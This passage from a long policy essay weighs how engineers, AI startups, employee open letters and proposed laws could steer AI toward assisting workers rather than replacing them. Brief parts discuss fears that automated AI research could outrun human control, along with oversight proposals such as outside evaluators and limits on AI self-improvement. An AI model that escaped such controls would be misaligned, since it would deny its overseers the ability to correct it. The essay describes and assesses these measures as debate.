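Barnett and colleagues don't want to delay full automation in any case. They think it would bring great wealth, and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize expects redistribution, investments and charity, rather than wages, to support people. Drago replies that many oil-rich states neglect their citizens because the states don't depend on their citizens' work. An engineer who shares Mechanize's hopes has no reason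 to refuse, even if refusing would change what gets built.

### The difference between eventually and now

Even if Mechanize is right that machines will one day do all paid work, it matters when that happens. A 50-year-old mechanic who plans to retire at 65 would lose ten years in the trade if the Automator arrived in five years, and none if it arrived in twenty. "It will happen eventually" is therefore a poor answer to someone who asks whether their own work matters this year. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that people can delay a technology or regulate its use.

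Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help speed up automation. Drago takes this as a sign that Mechanize doesn't act on its own theory, since nobody needs to recruit for something inevitable. That goes too far, because people can be sure that something will happen and still want it sooner. But if hiring an engineer speeds up automation, an engineer who turns down the job must delay it, even if only slightly.

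The order in which AI tools arrive could matter as well as the timing. If good assistive tools arrived several years before the Automator, airlines might build their training and safety procedures around skilled mechanics. Drago similarly argues that consumers can support a market for assistive AI only while they still have money to spend.

Drago also argues that people are morally responsible for their work whatever the incentives. Whether refusing has any effect is a separate question, and an engineer could reasonably refuse to build the Automator even if a colleague would quickly build it instead.

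### Measuring replaceability

Engineers who want to estimate how replaceable they are need to compare what would happen if they stayed with what would happen if they left. Their total output is the wrong measure because most of that work may get done without them.

Suppose the engineer would have stayed for *T* months and done *w* units of automation work a month. The post stays empty for *d* months, and then a replacement does *r* units a month. Let *e* stand for any work lost because other people also leave or slow down. It is negative if colleagues work harder to fill the gap. Then

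work lost = w × d + (w − r) × (T − d) + e

replaceability = 1 − work lost / (w × T)

At 100 percent, refusing has no effect on how much automation work gets done. The example below uses invented numbers for two people who would each have stayed 24 months, and it sets *e* at zero.

| | Ordinary engineer | Rare specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Work per month | 1 | 10 |
| Replacement's work per month | 0.98 | 6 |
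| Months the post is empty | 1 | 6 |
| Work lost while it is empty | 1 | 60 |
| Work lost because the replacement does less | 0.46 | 72 |
| Total lost | 1.46 out of 24 | 132 out of 240 |
| Replaceability | 94% | 45% |

The specialist does ten times as much work as the engineer, but the specialist's refusal has about 90 times as much effect. If the whole company does 2,000 units a month and all work counts equally, the engineer's refusal delays it by about half an hour and the specialist's by about two days. Even two days is a short delay for one company, and its rivals keep working during it.

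The effect on other people could change this. If the specialist's departure prompts 50 ordinary engineers to leave too, the company loses another 73 units. It also matters where the replacement comes from. Hiring someone from a rival sets the rival back, but hiring a new graduate may take nothing away from any other AI project.

AI is making many staff easier to replace. Agents can keep much of the work going while a post is empty and help a less experienced replacement catch up. This may matter less for the few people who choose research directions, as long as developers still rely on their judgement.

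The engineer's next job may matter far more than their resignation. In the example, resigning removes only 1.46 units of work on the Automator, but the engineer could then put 24 units into a tool for mechanics. If the new project couldn't otherwise have hired anyone, all 24 would be extra work on that tool. If it had ten equally good applicants, the engineer would be almost as replaceable there as in the old job.

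### Whether people with concerns should take the job

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have argued for years about whether to work at frontier developers. AI's effect on jobs is a side issue in that debate, but most of the arguments also apply to someone who wants to protect workers.

Those in favour of joining point out that a frontier developer has the best models, many of the best researchers and huge amounts of computing power. A cautious person may make better decisions than whoever would otherwise have been hired. Staff can also influence the company and warn the public if they see something dangerous. People early in their careers gain experience they could use elsewhere.

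Those against reply that a frontier developer mainly produces more powerful AI, and that work done there for other reasons tends to contribute to this. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make models safer, but it also helped turn them into products that people would pay for. Something similar could happen to a project for workers. To build a good assistant for mechanics, a team would need to record how experts diagnose faults, and those records could help train the Automator.

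Opponents also doubt that a new recruit can steer or warn effectively. Junior staff may not see the most sensitive information, and employees who go public can usually do so only once before losing their access, so they may wait too long for a clear moment to speak. When the harm is job loss, that moment may never come, because layoffs happen gradually at other companies and it is legal for a developer to sell a tool that leads to them. Joining may also be unnecessary for gaining experience, since anyone good enough to be hired as a researcher by a frontier developer can probably do valuable research elsewhere.

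Someone who cares about workers does more good than another person in the same job only if the job lets them act differently. An engineer who worries about mechanics but writes the same code as a colleague who doesn't has the same effect on mechanics. Someone who sets the tests for a new model, or decides whether software prompts an expert for their judgement, has more room to act on those worries. The comparison also has to include the best job they could take outside the AI developer. Cunningham now studies AI at METR instead of OpenAI, and others could design tools for a union or a company that employs skilled workers.

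For most engineers, neither joining an AI developer nor refusing to will change the pace of automation much. A stronger reason to stay away is that other organisations may need them more.

### What humans& has built

Andi Peng worked on training Claude at Anthropic, but came to dislike the company's emphasis on autonomy and left to build a different kind of AI. According to Landymore's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His*, she told the New York Times that Anthropic loved to highlight how many hours its models could work by themselves. "I think of machines and humans as complementary," she said.

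Peng founded humans& with Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, who had worked on the chatbot Grok at xAI; Georges Harik, an early Google employee; and Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor of psychology and computer science. By January 2026, about three months after it started, the company had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. It had about 20 employees and no product. The founders wanted to train models that ask questions, remember what people tell them and help groups work together. They compared their first idea to an instant messaging app with AI in the conversation.

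Landymore is sceptical of both the promise and the investors, who include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google Ventures. But the founders' sincerity matters less than what they can sell, and by January they had shown that investors would put a large sum into a company that promised not to replace people.

In October 2026, humans& launched Boba, its AI assistant for group chats. Other companies had already put AI assistants in group chats. Almost a year earlier, OpenAI had let up to 20 people share a conversation with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025). Three days before Boba's launch, the founder of the companion app Replika opened a similar assistant, Wabi, to the public. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that Wabi can plan a trip or make a shared calendar inside a chat.

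Helping a group to organise itself doesn't necessarily make anyone's expertise more valuable. An assistant that keeps track of who has agreed to do what might let a team finish more ambitious projects, but it might also do much of a project coordinator's job. Economists can't yet judge whether Boba meets the definition of worker-friendly AI, because it is too new for them to know whether companies that use it come to want more skilled people.

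The company has also trained a model called Ampersand, starting from GLM-5.3. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after a major round of extra training for work as an agent. So Peng left a developer that was training AI to work autonomously, and humans& then built on a model from another developer with a similar aim. Starting from an existing model spares a small company the cost of pretraining and still lets it teach the model to cooperate. But it leaves many early decisions about what the model learns to a company competing in the race.

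### Workshop Labs and Thinking Machines

Workshop Labs is trying to give each person their own AI model. Drago describes a model that learns from one person's data, follows that person's values and stays under their control. It could use knowledge that its owner has never written down, which a general-purpose model lacks. For instance, a translator's model might learn how a particular client likes contracts to read, and the translator would earn money from what the model produces.

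This would help workers differently from the AMT Assistant. If the model came to do the translations alone, its owner would have an income even though no one needed the owner's skill. The plan also depends on people keeping control of their models, but an employer could require a copy as a condition of hiring or record the same knowledge through its own software. Drago acknowledges that both his vision and Mechanize's are extremely speculative.

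Thinking Machines is much larger. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it, and in July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt existing models. In July 2026 it released its own model, Inkling, with open weights, so anyone can download it and train it further. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's mission as "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that the company built the model for organisations to customise and admits that it isn't the best available.

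| Company | What it offers | How workers could gain | How workers could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans& | AI that joins a group's conversations | Teams take on work they couldn't manage before | Companies need fewer people to coordinate |
| Workshop Labs | A model trained for one person | The person owns a model of their own expertise | Employers demand the model or copy the knowledge |
| Thinking Machines | Models that organisations can adapt | Experts have to teach and correct the model | The organisation keeps the knowledge and drops the experts |

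Workshop Labs most directly addresses the danger that a customer will use its product against workers, because the worker is the customer. Organisations that adapt Inkling may have very different aims from those of their staff. But Thinking Machines already sells to customers with money and data, while Workshop Labs must persuade individuals that a personal model is worth paying for.

### Whether competition squeezes the new companies too

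Thinking Machines lost three of its co-founders within months. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, as did the founding researcher Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

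A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". New companies can offer shares that may become very valuable, but established developers can pay more cash and their shares are less risky. The same source suggested that OpenAI may also have wanted to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike it when founders leave.

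Money may not have been the only reason. The lack of a clear product had frustrated some staff, although the former researcher said the company had since dealt with this. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that Thinking Machines may have struggled to get enough chips. Nvidia gives priority to its biggest customers, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have spent billions on data centres and deals with cloud providers. A young company has few customers to serve, so it can use most of its chips for research, but it may still not have enough.

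These departures complicate the idea of changing AI by leaving. The researchers who went back to OpenAI had already left once, and OpenAI could afford to rehire them. The same could happen to humans&. If a rival offered one of its researchers $100 million, an amount some developers have reportedly offered, matching it would take more than a fifth of what humans& had raised by January.

Competition may also be influencing what Thinking Machines builds. In November it announced Inkling 2 Small. According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, the company improved the model's agentic programming and particularly emphasized its ability to work alone for long periods. In one demonstration, Inkling 2 Small adapted another model without help in a little over four hours, at a cost of $426. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training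 methods and corrected its own mistakes.

A machine learning engineer would normally do that work, so the demonstration looks much closer to automation than the company's mission statement does. The feature could still help other experts, such as a doctor or lawyer who can't write code but wants to build a tool for their own practice. Thinking Machines may have wanted such a model from the start, so the emphasis on autonomy doesn't prove that rivals forced it to change course.

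The company's survival is evidence against the harshest version of the squeeze argument. After losing its co-founders, it trained two generations of models. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' general index, up from 13 for the earlier Inkling-Small, which would make it the best open-weights model from outside China. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* cites a person with knowledge of talks to raise at least $1 billion, on terms that would more than triple the company's 2025 valuation. A developer can evidently trail the leaders and still attract investors, at least while investors have plenty of money for AI.

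Those investors may expect the company to catch up, or to make money from agents. Neither humans& nor Thinking Machines has shown that it can fund itself from the profits of worker-friendly products, and Workshop Labs has not shown that enough people will pay for a model of their own. Until one of them does, their freedom to build something different depends on how long investors will wait.

These companies' products can be replaceable too. People could already chat in groups with ChatGPT or Wabi when Boba appeared, so humans& adds little by offering another group chat. It could add more by training models to work well with people and showing larger developers how to do it. Those developers might copy the methods if customers liked the results, and workers could then benefit even if humans& failed.

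## What staff can do together, and rules that bind every developer

A developer can replace one engineer who refuses to build the Automator, and an airline can replace one developer that refuses to sell it, because others are still willing. They couldn't do this if everyone refused together. Staff can try to organize a collective refusal through joint letters and campaigns, and governments can require one through laws that apply to every developer.

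### When each developer waits for the other

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race or hold back. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. The same is true for B, so each prefers to hold back only if the other does. They can get stuck racing for 2 each, even though both would get 4 if they held back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

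A can't be sure that B will hold back. If B holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should hold back if p is more than one half. With several rivals, A needs all of them to hold back. If each does so with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will is 51 percent with three rivals, so A should hold back, but only 41 percent with four, so A should race.

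Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harsher game, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. The game in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5. A promise of restraint from B then makes racing more attractive to A, so promises are not enough, but a penalty could be enough. If a law took 2 from the payoff of any developer that raced, racing would be worth 3 against a restrained rival and 0 against a racing one, so both would hold back.

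Safety may be closer to the stag hunt, because a slower race directly benefits a developer that fears a disaster. Worker-friendly AI is probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma. If B sells only the Assistant, A can win the airlines' business with the Automator, and A loses nothing when mechanics' wages fall. An agreement to protect workers would therefore need more enforcement than an agreement to protect everyone from a catastrophe.

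### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces it in full. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

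The signers don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nolan explains that they turned to the government because a neutral body could check that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules. That would give each developer the confidence it lacks in the stag hunt that the others will slow down too.

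The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman. Jared Kaplan also signed, five months after he defended the end of Anthropic's pause pledge by arguing that competitors were racing ahead. Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the first day's signatures with LinkedIn employee counts and found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

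The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure in the first premise of the squeeze argument. It's weaker evidence that staff can make an employer do something it doesn't want to. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Agreeing also required no immediate sacrifice from the companies. A tenth of Anthropic's staff would be very hard to replace if they all left at once, but signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed doesn't show that anyone is prepared to leave.

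In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Anthropic announced its training delay within days. The timing is consistent with staff having had some influence, but Amodei and his co-founders had similar worries of their own.

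### A letter against a military contract

Staff at Google and OpenAI had signed a riskier letter in February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use AI for mass domestic surveillance or killing people without human oversight. They argued that the government was trying to make each company fear the other would give in, and that this could work only if the companies didn't know where the others stood. In the table's terms, they hoped to turn a race into a stag hunt by showing everyone that staff elsewhere would support restraint.

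OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that month anyway. The letter's signers could reasonably count the agreement's stated limits as a partial success, though public criticism and executives' own views may have mattered as much as the letter. But they had asked the companies to refuse together, and OpenAI took on classified work while the government was punishing Anthropic for its refusal. Even when a letter shows executives what their staff think, a customer can still reward the first company to abandon a joint refusal.

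| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signers | Staff at Google and OpenAI | Staff and executives at several developers |
| Request | Employers should refuse certain military uses | The US government should support tools for pacing AI |
| Immediate cost to an employer that agreed | Possibly a military contract | None |
| What followed | OpenAI made a deal with stated limits | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Congress had passed no new law by early December |

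There has been no comparable union or staff campaign of note at a frontier developer about the jobs its products might eliminate. The San Francisco fundraiser that Sun described came closest, but it was a political event at which employees gave their own money, and nobody made demands of an employer. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2026, addresses the choice between replacing people and amplifying what they can do, but it comes from a broad outside coalition, not from developers' staff.

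Such a campaign would face more resistance than *Pacing the Frontier* did. Executives could sign that letter because it asked for government help with a danger they also feared. Staff who asked their employer to stop selling a profitable agent would risk lowering the value of their own shares. A smaller request might have a better chance. Staff at several developers could jointly ask their employers to publish results on how well people work with each new model, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, and no developer would lose much by doing so.

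### From a letter to proposed laws

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps toward pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators would work inside every frontier developer, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI had mentioned the same problem when signing the July letter.

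Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and on 29 September the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In November, Amodei turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally, and would report serious incidents.
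2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next.
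5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Evaluators could assure each developer that its rivals were complying, and any developer that didn't comply could be punished by having its model blocked. Amodei thinks voluntary action can't do this, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

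David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download and alter them.

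Sacks's objection is weaker if the rules apply only to the largest models. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that mandatory testing start above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most custom models. But a new company trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay for testing before it had many customers. Critics who favour regulation share some of the concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

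Regulatory capture could also hurt the companies that offer an alternative to automation. humans& built its model on an open-weight model, and Thinking Machines releases open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed developers stand to gain if regulators examine those models more closely. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them. If rules made it much harder to release or adapt open models, a start-up that wanted to build AI for workers might have to rent a model from a developer whose main business is agents.

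By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of this. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats will try to regulate it but that he expects the Trump administration to veto what they pass.

### Why a slower race may not change direction

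*Pacing the Frontier* doesn't address jobs, and Amodei's five principles deal with safety. His June proposal would let the government block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. A regulator with those powers couldn't stop a developer from selling the Automator just because it would lower mechanics' pay.

Slowing the race could still help workers. The invented firm, for example, made a profit of 45 with an assistive tool and 50 with a machine that replaced its worker. If new rules delayed the machine by two years, the firm would use the tool in the meantime. The worker would have two more years of pay and time to learn another trade, and legislators would have longer to prepare. Developers could also improve assistive tools during the delay. But unless something else changed, the firm would still buy the machine when it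 arrived.

Pacing might lead developers to sell more automation in the short run. A developer that had to wait before training its next model could use its chips to serve more customers with the current one, and many of those customers would want agents. In the contest model, resources not spent on racing go to worker-friendly projects only because the model includes no other use for them.

To change the direction of AI development, a policy has to alter what developers can earn from each kind of AI or what employers gain by using it. A government could do this without slowing AI.

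### The nine proposals of Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for governments to encourage worker-friendly AI.

| Area | What governments could do |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to support AI that helps nurses, doctors and teachers |
| Government expertise | Create a federal AI unit to advise other agencies |
| Research grants | Pay for research on AI that works well with people |
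| Prizes | Make developers compete for public money instead of choosing one in advance |
| Taxes | Tax the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than equipment and software |
| Antitrust | Examine mergers more strictly and stop predatory pricing |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say in how AI is developed and used |
| Workers' expertise | Give people more control over the use of their know-how to train AI |
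| Licensing | Relax rules that stop less qualified workers from using AI to do more |

Public spending could quickly create demand for worker-friendly products. In 2023, government insurance programmes paid 43 percent of America's $4.9 trillion health bill, and about 92 percent of spending on schools was public. The economists suggest, for example, that Medicare and Medicaid could adjust what they pay for care from nurse practitioners who use AI. Electronic health records offer a precedent. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of American hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. A team inside a frontier developer would find it much easier to get chips for an AI assistant for nurses if Medicare were ready to pay for it. Public spending would do little for aircraft mechanics, though, because the government doesn't pay most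 airlines' bills.

Taxes affect more employers. If lower taxes on employment saved the invented firm 10 percent of its worker's pay of 65, its profit with the assistive tool would rise from 45 to 51.5, and it would no longer prefer the machine. Sun objects that employers, not developers, decide what a tool does to jobs, and the tax cut partly answers this by changing the employer's decision. But the tax cut rewards employment more reliably than it rewards expertise. An airline that used the Automator would also get it, because the airline would still need people to follow the system's directions.

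Protecting workers' expertise could make that kind of automation more expensive. Firms increasingly train AI on the performance of their own staff, who have no more reason to cooperate than to train an apprentice meant to replace them. If the machine's maker had to pay workers for the expertise used to train it, and this raised the machine's price by 6, the firm's profit from the machine would fall to 44, below the 45 it makes with the tool.

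However, the AMT Assistant would also learn from cases that experienced technicians had handled. If both products cost 6 more, the firm would again prefer the machine. Mechanics would gain more from a right to choose who may use their knowledge, since they could sell it to the Assistant's maker and refuse the Automator's. One mechanic who refused would be as easy to replace as one engineer, but thousands negotiating through a union would be harder to replace, so this proposal probably depends on the one for worker voice.

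Two of the proposals could work against some of the workers they are meant to help. Relaxed licensing would let a nurse practitioner use AI to do some of a doctor's work, which is good for the nurse and for patients who wait too long. But in aviation, certification helps keep an airline from handing the Automator to "any kid with a screwdriver". Antitrust enforcement could stop dominant developers from buying or crushing a start-up with a different business model, but in some of the race models, spreading resources over more competitors makes the race faster. Amodei's plan for coordination depends on governments permitting more cooperation between rivals.

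Grants are small compared with total spending on AI. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which the economists consider enough to make a difference. That is less than half a percent of the $700 billion a year that David Shor said was going into AI in 2026. Grants would achieve more by funding neglected questions than by competing with frontier models. One such question is why some people do worse with AI than either they or the AI would do alone.

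A more basic objection to all nine is that moderate changes to taxes or purchasing won't keep expertise scarce if AI soon does nearly every job better and more cheaply than people can. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that capable is a distant prospect and that governments should prepare for several possible futures. Amodei sees a decent possibility that lasting job loss is "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. If he is right, governments will need ways to support people whose work no longer pays, whichever tools developers build first.

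### OpenAI's plan to share the gains

Most of OpenAI's proposals are of that second kind. Its white paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly from AI-driven growth, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on earnings from AI, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also suggests safety-net programmes that start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

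Such a fund could pay a translator after AI had made translation skills worthless. That might be better than a badly paid job, but it wouldn't preserve the translator's bargaining power, which Brynjolfsson fears people will lose when they depend on the owners of machines. The shorter week could even encourage automation, since an employer that pays the same weekly wage for four days instead of five pays 25 percent more per day. It would hurt employers unless people got as much done in the shorter week.

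eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* reports that OpenAI wants to shift taxation from labour to capital and corporate income. Depending on the details, this could change the direction of AI development by reducing the tax advantage of replacing workers, which the MIT economists also want to do. Alongside Anthropic's measures for displaced workers, Amodei supports a similar idea, tax incentives for employers that retain staff, which would reward firms for finding new work for them.

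Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some critics called the white paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats it as marketing by a company under pressure from competitors and a planned share sale. Nicastro (2026), of the free-market magazine Reason, dismisses most of it as old ideas that have already failed, but likes the proposal for health and retirement benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

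The charge that OpenAI's proposals are marketing is easiest to support where they would help its sales. OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity, which could bring public money to the companies that sell AI. But a wealth fund could still be a good idea even if OpenAI's motives were bad, and higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains would cost its shareholders money. Altman called the paper a starting point. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing grant recipients for further work.

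### What developers have lobbied for

Campaigning for a bill takes much more money and effort than publishing a proposal, so lobbying is a better guide to a developer's priorities. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to be more open about safety, and that it has argued for export controls on chips. In June he promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's proposals on testing and on job displacement. Spending on the job displacement proposals would be the clearest sign so far that a frontier developer wants binding rules about work.

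Other money from the AI industry has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund with industry backers, had $31 million left at the end of June after giving $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The fund says it supports "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework", which could mean either strict federal rules or weak ones that override stricter state laws.

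Overall lobbying figures show little about how much lobbying concerns jobs. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI, but they represent many kinds of clients, and the count doesn't separate jobs from copyright, chips or data centres. The campaigns developers have publicised most are about safety tests, transparency, open models and exports. A law on any of these could bind every developer without changing how profitable automation is.
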